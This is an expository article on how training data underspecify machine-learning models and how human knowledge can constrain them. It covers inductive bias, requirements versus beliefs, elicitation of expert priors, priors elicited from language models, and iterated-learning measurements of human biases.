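# Human expectations and inductive biases as constraints on machine learning

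## Why training data do not settle what a model learns

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. To build a program that tells malignant moles from harmless ones, engineers collect photographs labeled with the correct diagnosis and let an algorithm search for a rule that reproduces the diagnoses, rather than writing out the signs of malignancy themselves. This rule, usually a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, is called the model, or predictor. The model is meant for photographs that have not yet been diagnosed, but the examples only partly determine its answers for them, because many different functions reproduce the same diagnoses and give different answers for new photographs.

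People often know something that would narrow the choice of model. A doctor may know that a patient's risk never falls as a certain blood value rises, and a bank may know that it must not consider an applicant's sex. Researchers in statistics, psychology, software engineering and machine learning have developed ways to get such knowledge from people, called elicitation, and to build it into models. To make a model conform to this knowledge, they restrict the form of the function, change the training objective, train further on chosen examples, or pick among finished models.

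### Training, held-out data and inductive bias

A loss function measures how far each prediction is from the right answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights until the average loss over the training examples is low. A model could achieve this by memorising the examples, so engineers set aside some of the data before training and test the trained model on it. Accuracy on this data, called held-out performance, is the usual evidence that a model has learned something general.

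The test result is evidence about only one source of data. The reserved photographs come from the same clinics and cameras as the training photographs, so an incidental feature of those clinics' photographs that helps a model in training also helps it in the test.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that fit with the training examples is never enough to choose a rule. The only rule that adds nothing to the examples is a list of them, which predicts nothing about new cases. A learner therefore needs some other way to choose between rules. Mitchell called this bias, which he defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), a review of the several meanings of "bias" in AI, stresses that this sense of the word is limited and implies neither prejudice nor error. The usual term now is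 inductive bias, and it applies to human learners as much as to machines.

*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the simple example of an engineer who fits a straight line, y = Ax + B, and so has decided before seeing any data that the answer is a straight line. If the true relation is y = x², no amount of data will make the model correct. This bias is easy to see and dispute, but much of the bias in neural networks is harder to see. The architecture, the loss function and the algorithm that updates the weights all favour some solutions over others, and engineers often discover which ones only by noticing that a method works on one kind of data and fails on another.

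Training data carry inductive bias too. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of a person classifying a picture, who separates the object from its background and knows that only the object matters. A network that has seen few pictures lacks this knowledge and may classify them by background. Engineers can supply some of it by adding distorted copies of the pictures to the training set, a technique called data augmentation.

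### Underspecification

The inductive biases of modern training procedures are often too weak to single out one model, and even a model they did single out might not be the right one. Most later work calls this condition underspecification, the name it was given in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022). The paper analyzes pipelines, the full procedures that engineers follow to train and validate predictors.

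The definition needs a few symbols. Let F be the set of all functions that the chosen type of model can express, and let P be the distribution that the training data come from. The risk of a predictor f is its average loss on fresh examples from P:

R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Training searches F for a predictor f with low risk. The pipeline is underspecified when it could return many predictors whose risks are about equal and close to the lowest attainable. D'Amour and colleagues call this set of near-optimal predictors F*. Held-out evaluation cannot distinguish between them, because a held-out score estimates R(f), which is nearly the same for every member of F*. This matters when the members have different inductive biases and so give different predictions on data from another distribution, such as next year's patients or a new hospital's scanner. F* may well contain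 a predictor that behaves as people want, but nothing in the pipeline favors it over the others.

Statisticians already knew that many models can fit the same data equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) discusses underspecification alongside it. D'Amour and colleagues added an emphasis on behaviour outside the training distribution and examples from working systems in fields from computer vision to medical genomics. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), a plain-language summary from Google Research, explains that behaviour in deployment can vary from one training run to the next even after engineers have dealt with badly curated data and a mismatch between the task in training and the task in use.

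Training runs can differ because a random number generator usually sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. A different seed can lead to a different member of F*. This variation is still a concern in medical imaging. By an earlier estimate, 86% of image-classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers run a more than 5% risk of falsely claiming to beat a rival method, but that estimate left out variation between seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes it in simulations and finds that a claim of superiority then needs more evidence. The work is preliminary and takes its figures for seed variation from other studies.

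### A two-feature example

The whole problem fits into a model with two weights. Let the prediction be

f(x1, x2) = w1·x1 + w2·x2,

and suppose that in every training example x2 equals x1 and the target y equals x1 as well. Perhaps two instruments recorded the same quantity. An example in which both inputs have the value t then asks that (w1 + w2)·t = t. Every pair of weights with w1 + w2 = 1 satisfies this exactly. The pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) all have zero error, in training and on held-out data alike, because in the held-out data x2 equals x1 too. More data of the same kind change nothing, since the millionth example yields the same equation as the first.

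Now suppose the instruments give different readings, and the new input is (1, 0). The prediction is w1, so the three models predict 1, 0 and 5. For a general input (a, b), the prediction is b + w1·(a − b). All the models therefore agree when a = b, and otherwise their predictions diverge in proportion to the difference between a and b.

Training still returns an answer. Gradient descent, the standard method, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Because the two inputs are always equal, each step changes w1 and w2 by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Weights that start at (0, 0) therefore end at (0.5, 0.5). This is the minimum-norm solution, the perfect fit with the smallest w1² + w2², and its prediction for (1, 0) is 0.5. Weights that start at (0.6, −0.2) end at (0.9, 0.1), and weights that start at (−0.2, 0.6)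 end at (0.1, 0.9). The same data and algorithm can therefore give 0.5, 0.9 or 0.1 for the new input, depending on an arbitrary starting point.

Choosing 0.5 assumes that the two features matter equally, so it is not a neutral answer. That assumption comes from neither the data nor any person. A general preference for simplicity does not help much either. Preferring as few features as possible leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) tied, and preferring a small sum of absolute weights leaves every w1 between 0 and 1 tied.

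A person who knows that x2 is irrelevant can set w2 = 0, and since w1 + w2 = 1, this gives w1 = 1. Someone who knows only that the prediction should never fall when either input rises can still rule out negative weights, which narrows the possible predictions on (1, 0) from any number to those between 0 and 1. A single training example with inputs (1, 0) and target 1 would also force w1 = 1 without any expert, so human knowledge matters most where such examples are rare, or expensive or dangerous to collect.

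### Structural failure

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, another way in which a model with excellent held-out performance can go wrong. Their example is surgical ink in medical images. Doctors mark lesions that already worry them, so ink tends to accompany malignancy in the training images. A model that uses the ink will therefore outperform one that uses only the lesion, both in training and on held-out images, but it will fail wherever the ink is absent or means something else. Retraining with other seeds will not produce a model that avoids this failure, because the best predictors on these data, which make up F*, must all use the ink.

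A small change to the two-feature example produces this. Suppose x1 now equals the target y plus a random error, where y and the error are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The ink, x2, still equals y exactly in the training data. The only pair of weights with zero error is now (0, 1), which relies on the ink alone. If w2 is fixed at 0, the best choice is w1 = 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and so leaves half of the variance in y unexplained.

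The same human statement, "ignore x2", leaves held-out performance unchanged when the pipeline is underspecified but lowers it considerably when the failure is structural. In real systems the difference is a matter of degree, because someone has to choose the tolerance for "near-optimal". A fall in held-out accuracy is also ambiguous. It may mean that x2 predicts well here but would mislead elsewhere, or that x2 is informative everywhere and the expert was mistaken. Deciding between these explanations requires data from another setting or knowledge of how x2 gets its values, because the training distribution is consistent with both.

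### Beliefs and requirements

The instruction "ignore x2" can express a belief about the world, which data could correct, or a requirement on the system, which applies whatever the data show. Let x1 be a loan applicant's income and x2 a score for the applicant's neighbourhood. An analyst might believe that among people with equal incomes, neighbourhood makes no difference to repayment. A regulator might require that a bank not treat two people with equal incomes differently because of where they live. Both statements put the same constraint on the model, w2 = 0. If neighbourhood turned out to predict repayment quite well, the analyst would have to withdraw the claim, but the regulator's rule would still apply and the bank would have to accept less accurate predictions.

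Software engineers distinguished what is true from what people want long before the distinction mattered for machine learning. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) borrowed terms from grammar, calling statements indicative if they describe what is true of the environment whatever the machine does, and optative if they describe what people want the machine to make true. He wrote E for the indicative statements about the environment, R for the requirement, and S for the specification of the machine, and held that a sound design lets one deduce R from E and S together.

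His lift example shows why he kept E separate. The requirement is that the car should stop at the floor. The specification is to cut the motor when the floor's sensor switches on. This works only because the sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it halts a quarter of an inch short. If the brakes wear and the car travels 12 inches, the machine still meets its specification, but passengers face a step. The belief about how far the car travels was false, and rewriting the requirement would not correct it.

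Machine learning researchers can easily confuse statements of fact with statements about what people want. Mitchell's list of useful biases, as *AI Biases as Asymmetries* reports it, includes both factual knowledge of the domain and the intended use of what the system learns. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of 287 papers, found the same mixture in how researchers apply the word "spurious" to correlations that a model should not use. The word referred to correlations that fail to generalise to new data in 44% of the papers, correlations irrelevant to the task in 36%, harmful ones in 28%, and ones that a human would not use in 18% (some papers fell into more than one group). Whether a correlation generalises is a question of fact, but whether it is harmful enough to forbid depends partly on what people will accept. If a paper calls a feature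 spurious without saying in which sense, readers cannot tell what would count against the claim.

A behavioural requirement is an explicit, testable statement of how a model should behave. D'Amour and colleagues call it a contract, a term they took from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which argues that trusting a model always means expecting it to keep some particular contract, that people should state which one, and that accuracy is only one contract among many. Privacy and non-discrimination can also be contracts. A contract can also rest on a belief. Someone who thinks that the number of commas in a text is irrelevant to its meaning may demand that a text classifier ignore commas, because a classifier that counts them is unlikely to stay accurate on new texts. Evidence that commas do carry information would undercut that demand.

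### From statement to constraint to check

Using either kind of statement takes several steps, which the two-feature model illustrates. First, someone has to state that x2 is irrelevant. Hullman and colleagues (2022) observe in *The worst of both worlds* that researchers seldom write down their expectations about which predictors are valid. Someone then has to translate the statement into mathematics. In a linear model it becomes w2 = 0, but in a network with millions of weights, no single number represents whether the model uses x2. D'Amour and colleagues write that the field still needs better interfaces for domain knowledge.

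The engineer can then impose the expectation in several ways. Deleting x2 from the inputs is a hard constraint, since the trained model cannot violate it. Another option is to add a penalty to the training objective, such as λ·w2², where λ sets the penalty's weight. In the original example, any positive λ, however small, makes (1, 0) the unique best solution, because only that solution fits the data perfectly with no penalty. In the ink version, the penalty trades off against the fit to the data. With λ = 1, the optimum is w1 = w2 = 1/3, so the model still relies on the ink. The engineer might also add examples in which x1 and x2 differ, or train many models and keep one whose w2 is close to zero.

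The last step is to check the statement, and the method depends on whether it is a requirement or a belief. For a requirement, it is enough in principle to run a stress test that holds x1 fixed, varies x2 and records whether the prediction changes. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* formalises the smallest test that can decide between two candidates that fit the data equally well, and here one input off the line x1 = x2 is sufficient. For a belief, the same test shows only that the engineer imposed it correctly. Finding out whether x2 really is irrelevant requires new observations of the world.

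Some software engineers want to define requirements at the start of development. The manifesto *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) proposes a pipeline in which those requirements guide every later phase, including testing. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) add a way to return from testing to earlier steps. They apply Jackson's scheme to learned systems and treat each failed test as evidence that at least one of the domain assumptions (D), the specification (S) and the requirements (R) needs revision.

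Bennaceur and colleagues demonstrate their search on an automated brake in a driving simulator, in which a learned detector looks for pedestrians and a conventional controller applies the brakes. They varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with children, some with pedestrians crossing from left to right, and some with bad weather. When the car fails in conditions it should handle, the remedy may be to change the system, for example with new training data or a different detection threshold, or to make the requirement more precise. A failure in extreme fog instead suggests an unstated assumption about visibility, and the remedy is to state the limits within which the car may drive. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that their search finds every failure, since it varies only the features that someone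 has already listed.

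## Asking experts for probabilities and relevant features

Few experts hold beliefs as definite as "x2 is irrelevant". A doctor may think that a treatment works for about 60% of patients and still not be surprised by 50% or 70%. Bayesian statistics can make use of such a belief. Before looking at the data D, the analyst writes it as a probability distribution p(θ) over the unknown quantity θ, here the success rate. This distribution is the prior. Bayes' rule then gives

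p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ),

where p(D | θ) is the probability of the data if the unknown quantity equals θ. The result, p(θ | D), is the posterior, which combines the belief with the data.

Prior elicitation means getting p(θ) from someone who knows the subject. Statisticians have worked on it since the 1960s. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, defines elicitation as both questioning the expert and calculating a distribution from the answers.

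### From answers to a distribution

In *elicito*, which presents a software package for eliciting expert judgments, Bockting and Bürkner (2025) follow earlier statisticians in dividing the process into four stages. During setup, the analyst chooses the experts and the quantities to ask about. The analyst then asks the questions, fits a distribution to the answers, and reviews the result with the expert. If something looks wrong to the expert, they return to an earlier stage.

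For the success rate, the analyst might ask the doctor for a value that the true rate is equally likely to be above or below, and then for a range around it that has a 50% chance of containing the true rate. Suppose she answers 0.60 for the value and 0.53 to 0.68 for the range. The usual distribution for a rate is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1)·(1−θ)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). Beta(12, 8) matches her answers closely. The analyst can then tell her that, under this distribution, about 12 of the next 20 patients should respond, and the chance that five or fewer do is only about 2%. If 2% seems too low to her, her range was too narrow, and she can widen it before any data arrive.

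A success rate is a parameter of the statistical model that doctors already think about, but many parameters are less familiar. In the two-feature model, w1·x1 + w2·x2, the weight w1 is the change in the prediction when x1 rises by one and x2 stays fixed. An expert who has only ever seen the two features rise together knows that y rises by one whenever x1 does. She may well answer 1 for w1 and, by the same reasoning, 1 for w2, but a model with those weights predicts twice the right value. Mikkola and colleagues give neural networks as the extreme case, because a network's thousands of weights have no interpretation that an expert could judge.

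The alternative is to ask about outcomes that the expert can observe, such as the range of blood pressures she expects among 60-year-old patients. She will find this easier, but the analyst then has to work backwards from outcomes to parameters. Bockting and Bürkner's package does this by drawing parameters from a trial prior, simulating outcomes, and measuring the gap between those outcomes and the expert's answers. It then uses gradient descent to adjust the prior and shrink the gap.

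Many different priors may fit the expert's answers equally well, so elicitation has its own underspecification problem. Bockting and Bürkner recommend repeating the fit from several random starting points and showing the expert the range of resulting priors. If she finds some of them implausible, her answers so far do not determine her belief, and the analyst needs to ask for more.

The number of questions also grows quickly with the size of the model. A prior over several parameters, called a joint prior, has to express how they vary together. One common way needs m(m + 1)/2 numbers for m parameters, or 55 for ten parameters and 5,050 for a hundred. Mikkola and colleagues conclude that many methods for joint priors are hard to apply beyond textbook examples.

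### The price of overconfidence

Suppose the treatment now succeeds in 5 of 20 patients. With a Beta prior, each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 1 to b. The sum a + b therefore works like a number of observations, and *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita et al., 2024) uses it to measure how concentrated a prior is. The doctor's Beta(12, 8) prior has the weight of 20 observations, as much as the new data. Her posterior is Beta(17, 23), with mean 17/40 = 0.425, halfway between her prior mean of 0.60 and the observed rate of 0.25.

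A colleague who also expects 0.60 but is less sure of it might have a Beta(3, 2) prior, which has the weight of only five observations. Updating it on the same 20 patients gives Beta(8, 17), with mean 8/25 = 0.32.

If the true rate is 0.25, the doctor's estimate is wrong by 0.175 and her colleague's by 0.07. Her 95% interval, from about 0.28 to 0.58, also excludes the true value. Her error is so large because her prior carries the weight of 20 patients, which her experience did not support. If the success rate stayed at 25%, she would need 120 patients in all to bring her posterior mean within 0.05 of the true rate, and her colleague would need 30. But a confident prior helps when the expert is right. With a true rate of 0.60, the typical error after 20 patients is about 0.055 under the doctor's Beta(12, 8) prior, 0.088 under her colleague's Beta(3, 2) prior and 0.11 from the data alone.

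Data from more patients eventually correct a wrong belief about a success rate. In the two-feature model, where the data fix only the sum w1 + w2, a wrong belief can persist however many examples there are. Suppose the analyst gives each weight an independent normal prior of the same width, centred on the expert's guess. As examples accumulate, the posterior mean approaches whichever pair of weights summing to 1 is closest to the expert's guesses. Guesses of 0.8 and 0 lead to (0.9, 0.1), while guesses of 0 and 0.8 lead to (0.1, 0.9). The difference between the weights comes entirely from the expert. An elicited prior can therefore determine which model is selected when the data cannot distinguish between them, but those data cannot show whether the selection was wrong.

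### Biases and groups of experts

Most people cannot readily express what they know as probabilities. Mikkola and colleagues warn that people will give probabilities if asked, but perhaps after very little thought. Even people with good statistical training take mental shortcuts that distort their answers, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s.

One of these distortions is anchoring, in which people start from whatever number is at hand and adjust it too little. If the analyst mentions that a similar drug worked for 70% of patients, the doctor's estimate will probably move towards 70%. Asking for her central estimate first can also anchor the range that follows and make it too narrow, so the analyst may do better to ask for the extremes first. Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so a doctor who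 lost a patient last week may underrate the treatment. Framing is the effect of a question's wording on the answer. The doctor's estimates of how many patients will recover and how many will not may not add up to the total, so the analyst can ask both questions and discuss any discrepancy with her.

When analysts ask several experts, they must also combine the answers. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, aims at a single distribution that the group accepts. In the process outlined in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025), the experts first receive training in probability, then make individual judgements, discuss them under a facilitator and work towards a consensus. The analyst fits a distribution to what they agree on. In one variant, which Selby and colleagues describe as the roulette method, each participant places chips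 in bins to build a histogram. Making individual judgements before the discussion makes it harder for the first speaker to anchor everyone else, and the discussion lets one expert point out evidence that another has missed. A forceful participant can still sway the group, so the result depends heavily on the facilitator.

Cooke's method does not require the experts to agree. They also answer seed questions whose answers the analyst already knows. The analyst then averages their distributions, weighting each expert by how accurate and informative their seed answers were. An expert whose 90% intervals contain the true value only half the time loses influence, however senior she is. This guards against overconfidence if skill on the seed questions carries over to the question of interest.

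In the Delphi method, participants give quartiles, receive anonymous feedback on what the others said, and revise their answers in rounds. Anonymity keeps junior experts from deferring to a famous colleague, though people may still move towards the majority simply because it is the majority.

None of these procedures makes experts independent. Suppose two doctors both give the distribution Beta(12, 8), and the analyst multiplies the two as if they were separate pieces of evidence. The result, Beta(23, 15), has nearly twice the weight of either doctor's distribution. If both doctors learned from the same patients, the extra confidence is unjustified.

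There is little evidence that one way of asking works better than another. Mikkola and colleagues found very few projects that had empirically compared several elicitation methods, each in a narrow application, and no equivalent of machine learning's standard benchmarks. Methods are hard to compare partly because nobody can observe the belief that a method is supposed to capture. The expert's satisfaction with the result may suffer from the same biases as her answers, and a short session may only mean that she hurried. Mikkola and colleagues suggest training people on data from a known distribution and then checking whether a method recovers it. This would test whether elicitation captures a belief faithfully, whereas Cooke's seed questions test whether the expert's beliefs are accurate.

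Such doubts help explain why few analysts use formal elicitation. Mikkola and colleagues also blame software that does not fit into the usual modelling tools, and methods that work only for particular models. They base this partly on their own experience with people who build Bayesian models. Machine learning has similar shortcomings, and a survey by Kerrigan and colleagues found that its researchers could elicit knowledge more rigorously.

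### Choosing which feature to ask about

Experts can contribute whole decision rules, but knowing which features matter is often enough. Many models can fit a data set with hundreds of features and few examples, and no expert wants to answer hundreds of questions to narrow them down. *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses the training data to help choose the next question.

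Their model is a linear regression in which most features should have no effect. Each feature's weight has a prior probability ρ of being drawn from a normal distribution and is otherwise exactly zero. The expert can estimate a weight or, more easily, say whether the feature is relevant.

Her answers may be wrong, so the method treats each one as a noisy measurement that is correct with probability π. In the experiments on product and restaurant reviews, ρ was 0.3. Leaving the training data aside, the answer "relevant" raises the probability that a feature matters from 0.3 to

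(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

when π is 0.9, but only to 0.5 when π is 0.7. An unreliable expert thus moves the model less, and strong evidence in the data can outweigh her. The analyst fixes π in advance, however, and the model assumes that mistakes about different features are unrelated. Someone who has misunderstood what "relevant" means will make the same mistake again and again, and the model will count every repetition as fresh evidence.

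To choose a question, the program works out for each remaining feature j how much an answer would be expected to change the predictions:

gain(j) = E[ Σᵢ KL( p(y | xᵢ, D, answer) ‖ p(y | xᵢ, D) ) ].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the predictions for training input xᵢ with and without the expert's answer. Because she has not answered yet, the program averages over her possible answers, weighting each by its probability under the current model. It asks about the feature with the largest expected gain, updates the model with her reply and calculates again. The expected gain is low if the feature's relevance or irrelevance is already nearly certain under the current model, or if the feature barely affects any prediction.

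Daee and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with ten training examples and up to 200 features, ten of them relevant. Predictions improved from the first answers. When the questions came in random order, the error with 200 features was still high after 50 answers. In one of these simulations, the error on the training examples began to rise as answers accumulated while the error on new examples fell, so an engineer who looked only at training error would have wrongly concluded that the expert was making the predictions worse.

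They then predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews from 465 words. Training on 100 reviews gave a mean squared error of 1.20. Lowering the error to 1.18 took 25 answers from a simulated expert when the program chose the questions, and 185 when it asked at random. Adding rated reviews instead took 94 reviews picked at random, or 12 picked by an algorithm. The improvement is small in absolute terms, and the simulated expert's answers came from a model fitted to the remaining reviews, nearly 3,000 of them.

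In a smaller study with real people, ten university students and researchers marked 824 words from Amazon reviews of kitchen appliances as relevant, irrelevant or uncertain, and the program then drew on these stored answers. For all ten participants, choosing questions by expected gain lowered the error faster than asking them in random order. This is good evidence for the selection rule, but anyone can tell that a word like "broke" matters in an appliance review. Specialists judging the relevance of genes, for example, would have a harder task, and their π might be much lower.

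### Language models as a source of priors

Because experts are expensive, researchers have begun to ask large language models instead. These models are trained to produce text from enormous collections of writing, including much of the scientific literature. Selby and colleagues prompt a model to play an expert and follow an elicitation protocol, and require it to reply with a distribution such as Beta(1, 1).

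Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, ask language models for a mean and a standard deviation for every weight in a linear model. They word the request in 100 different ways and average the resulting distributions into one prior. Their most practical test is predicting urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in the home. Labels are scarce because a professional has to analyse a urine sample for each one. With the language models' priors, the predictor reached good accuracy more than six months earlier in the study than with a standard uninformative prior.

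*How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) also reports gains, in modeling harmful side effects in clinical trials. Language-model priors with 80% of the training data did as well as or better than a conventional meta-analytic approach with all of it. The best results came from "blind" prompts, which left out information on the disease, so knowledge of the disease may not explain the gain. *OpenEstimate* (2025) gives a more modest estimate of what the models know. Across six leading models of the time, a prior was about as informative as five samples from the population in question.

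Direct comparisons with human experts are scarce. Selby and colleagues compared their models' answers with distributions for typical effect sizes that an earlier study had elicited from six psychology researchers, but only qualitatively. *HapBO* (2026) reports a more telling result from a specialised neuroscience problem, in which a program searches for good settings using as few trials as possible. With a prior from a language model alone, the search did no better than an ordinary search without one. When the researchers added one informative sentence of human expertise to the prompt, the search matched the ordinary search's final result in less than half as many trials. On this one task, the useful knowledge came from the person, and the language model translated it into a distribution.

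Language models also have biases. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked models and people how likely men are to be pilots, among other judgements. The order of the questions shifted the models' answers but not the people's. The models also gave higher prior probabilities than the people did, and their answers varied less, so repeated queries to a model will not show the range of opinion that a panel of people would.

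LLMs are severely overconfident when asked for intervals. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for 95% intervals on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, but letting a model reason for longer brought no consistent benefit. A correction much like Cooke's use of seed questions did help. Hobor and colleagues measured each model's errors on 30% of the questions and rescaled its intervals for the rest, which brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. An analyst can do this only with enough similar questions whose answers are already known.

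Testing such priors is difficult because the model may have seen the test data, which is rarely a problem with human experts. Popular data sets appear in countless tutorials, sometimes along with the fitted weights. If a prior already contains the data, Bayes' rule counts them twice. For example, someone who starts with no opinion, Beta(1, 1), and sees the 5 successes in 20 patients then holds Beta(6, 16). Updating on the same patients again gives Beta(11, 31), which has almost double the weight despite no new evidence. A benchmark score from such a prior is also a poor guide to performance on a new problem. Capstick and colleagues chose the infection data partly because they were private.

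Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, collected 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, after the models' training had ended. With 20 training examples, a prior from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave an error 5.8% lower than the best conventional prior, which centres every weight on zero. The advantage shrank with more examples and was gone by 100. The model cannot have memorised these sales, but it may well have learned in training that larger houses cost more. For practical purposes that knowledge is as legitimate as an estate agent's.

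Zou and Liu also checked whether the model used the meaning of the features. When they gave the columns neutral names and attached the descriptions to the wrong columns, the prior followed the descriptions in all 20 shuffles. When they removed both names and descriptions, the models gave weights at or near zero.

They also found that asking repeatedly adds very little. The errors in the models' answers correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated queries, rewordings and the two companies' models, and an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. Multiplying the answers together as if they were independent evidence produces false confidence, as in the example of the two doctors with the same patients. Much of the shared error comes from the same confusion as in the two-feature example. The models report how the outcome changes with each feature on its own, but the regression needs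 each feature's effect with the others held fixed.

A wider test on 18 problems, selected by a rule fixed in advance, gave mixed results. With 20 training examples, the language-model prior beat the best conventional prior on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%, and made little difference on eight. On the other four it was worse, by 8.8% to 57%, though two of these used synthetic data whose descriptions did not match how the data were generated. Most of the evidence comes from one small model, and a stronger one might do better. For now, the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain, so Zou and Liu advise against simply trusting the model's stated uncertainty. Their safer alternative is to mix the elicited prior with a vague one, in proportions determined by the data. This kept the error within 7.5% of the best available option on every external problem.

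## Measuring people's inductive biases and passing them to neural networks

Experts can state some of their beliefs as probabilities, but people also rely on preferences that they never notice. Someone who reads the numbers 2, 4, 6 expects 8, although countless other rules fit. They would struggle to say how probable each of those rules seemed beforehand. Psychologists infer such preferences, called inductive biases, from people's answers to many small questions. If researchers can measure these biases and transfer them to a neural network, they could help choose between the models that an underspecified training procedure leaves open.

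### Iterated learning

One way to measure a bias grew out of research on how languages change. People learn a language from others who had to learn it themselves, so each generation's learning habits affect what the next one hears. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyse this process as a chain of learners. The first learner sees some data, settles on a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses that hypothesis to produce new data. Each later learner sees only the data produced by the one before and does the same.

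Griffiths and Kalish assume that all learners have the same prior, P(h), and that each learner samples a hypothesis from her posterior. If the posterior gives a hypothesis a probability of 70%, she adopts it 70% of the time. Psychologists often observe roughly this behaviour, which they call probability matching.

Under these assumptions the chain settles on the prior. To see why, suppose that one learner's hypothesis already follows the prior, so that she holds hypothesis j with probability P(j). Across all the hypotheses she might hold, she produces data d with probability P(d) = Σⱼ P(d | j)·P(j). The next learner then adopts hypothesis i with probability

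Σ_d P(i | d)·P(d) = Σ_d P(d | i)·P(i) = P(i).

The first equality is Bayes' rule. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under hypothesis i add up to 1. The next learner's hypothesis therefore also follows the prior, as does every later learner's.

This shows that once the distribution of learners' hypotheses matches the prior, it stays there. Each learner's hypothesis depends on the past only through the previous learner's, so the sequence of hypotheses is a Markov chain. A Markov chain with a finite number of states approaches a single long-run distribution from any starting point, as long as every state can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not merely cycle. Under these conditions, the distribution of hypotheses approaches the prior. The original data directly affect only the first learner's inference, while the prior affects every learner's.

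A chain with two hypotheses makes this concrete. Let A have a prior probability of 0.8 and B one of 0.2, and let each learner pass on a single datum, a or b. People who hold A produce a 90% of the time, and people who hold B produce b 90% of the time. A learner who sees a gives A the posterior probability

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.72/0.74 ≈ 0.973.

If she sees b, she assigns A a probability of 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.308. The next learner therefore holds A with probability 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308 ≈ 0.906 if the previous learner held A, and with probability 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 ≈ 0.374 if the previous learner held B.

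In the long run, the share p of learners who hold A must satisfy p = 0.906p + 0.374(1 − p), which gives p = 0.8, the prior. Convergence is fast. If the first learner holds B, the chance of A is 0.374 for the next learner, 0.573 for the one after, and 0.79 after seven steps. More reliable data would slow convergence without changing the long-run share. With data that are right 99.9% of the time, the chain takes about 110 learners to halve its distance from 0.8, so an experimenter who wants to see the prior soon should let each person pass on very little information.

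An experiment with 288 psychology students tested whether real people behave this way. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and predicted the height of a vertical one. The students formed 32 "families" of nine. The first member of each family trained on 50 pairs of bars that followed a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or no pattern. She then predicted the heights for 50 widths without feedback, half of them new to her. Those widths and her predicted heights became the next student's training pairs.

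By the ninth student, 28 of the 32 chains of students had settled on a rising line, regardless of what the first student saw. Three chains ended on a falling line, and one had not settled. Nobody had asked the students which relations they considered likely. People may well give falling lines a small prior probability, but 32 short chains are too few to measure it.

Real transmission also breaks some of the assumptions. People have different priors, so when a chain passes through many people, we cannot tell whose bias it reveals. The method in Griffiths, Christian and Kalish's *Using category structures to test iterated learning as a method* can avoid this problem because it can build each new trial from an earlier answer by the same participant instead of another participant. In later models of language, if each learner hears several teachers, or if the languages depend on the structure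 of the world they describe, the long-run outcome reflects those conditions as well as the prior.

### When learners pick the most probable hypothesis

The derivation also fails if learners always pick the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. In the two-hypothesis chain, such a learner picks A after seeing a and B after seeing b. The chance of a switch is then 10% in either direction, so in the long run learners hold A only half the time, despite its prior of 0.8. Any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.9 would give the same result. Above 0.9, a single b can no longer outweigh the prior, and every learner after the first picks A. An experimenter who saw learners hold A half the time therefore could not tell whether their prior preference for it was slight or strong.

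Picking the most probable hypothesis can also exaggerate a slight bias. Suppose that the prior for A is 0.51, that half of all data are equally likely under A and B, and that the other half point to the wrong hypothesis only 1% of the time. Whenever the datum is uninformative, the learner relies on her prior and picks A. A learner therefore picks A with probability 0.505 if the previous learner held B, and picks B with probability 0.005 if the previous learner held A. In the long run, 0.505/0.51, or about 99%, of learners hold A.

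*Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that a property shared by nearly every language need not come from a strong constraint in the mind, because cultural transmission can amplify a weak one. The same caution applies when copying human biases into a machine. A transmission chain gives good evidence about which hypotheses people prefer, but it is much harder to infer how strongly they prefer them, because that inference depends on how people turn a posterior into a choice.

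### Markov chain Monte Carlo with people

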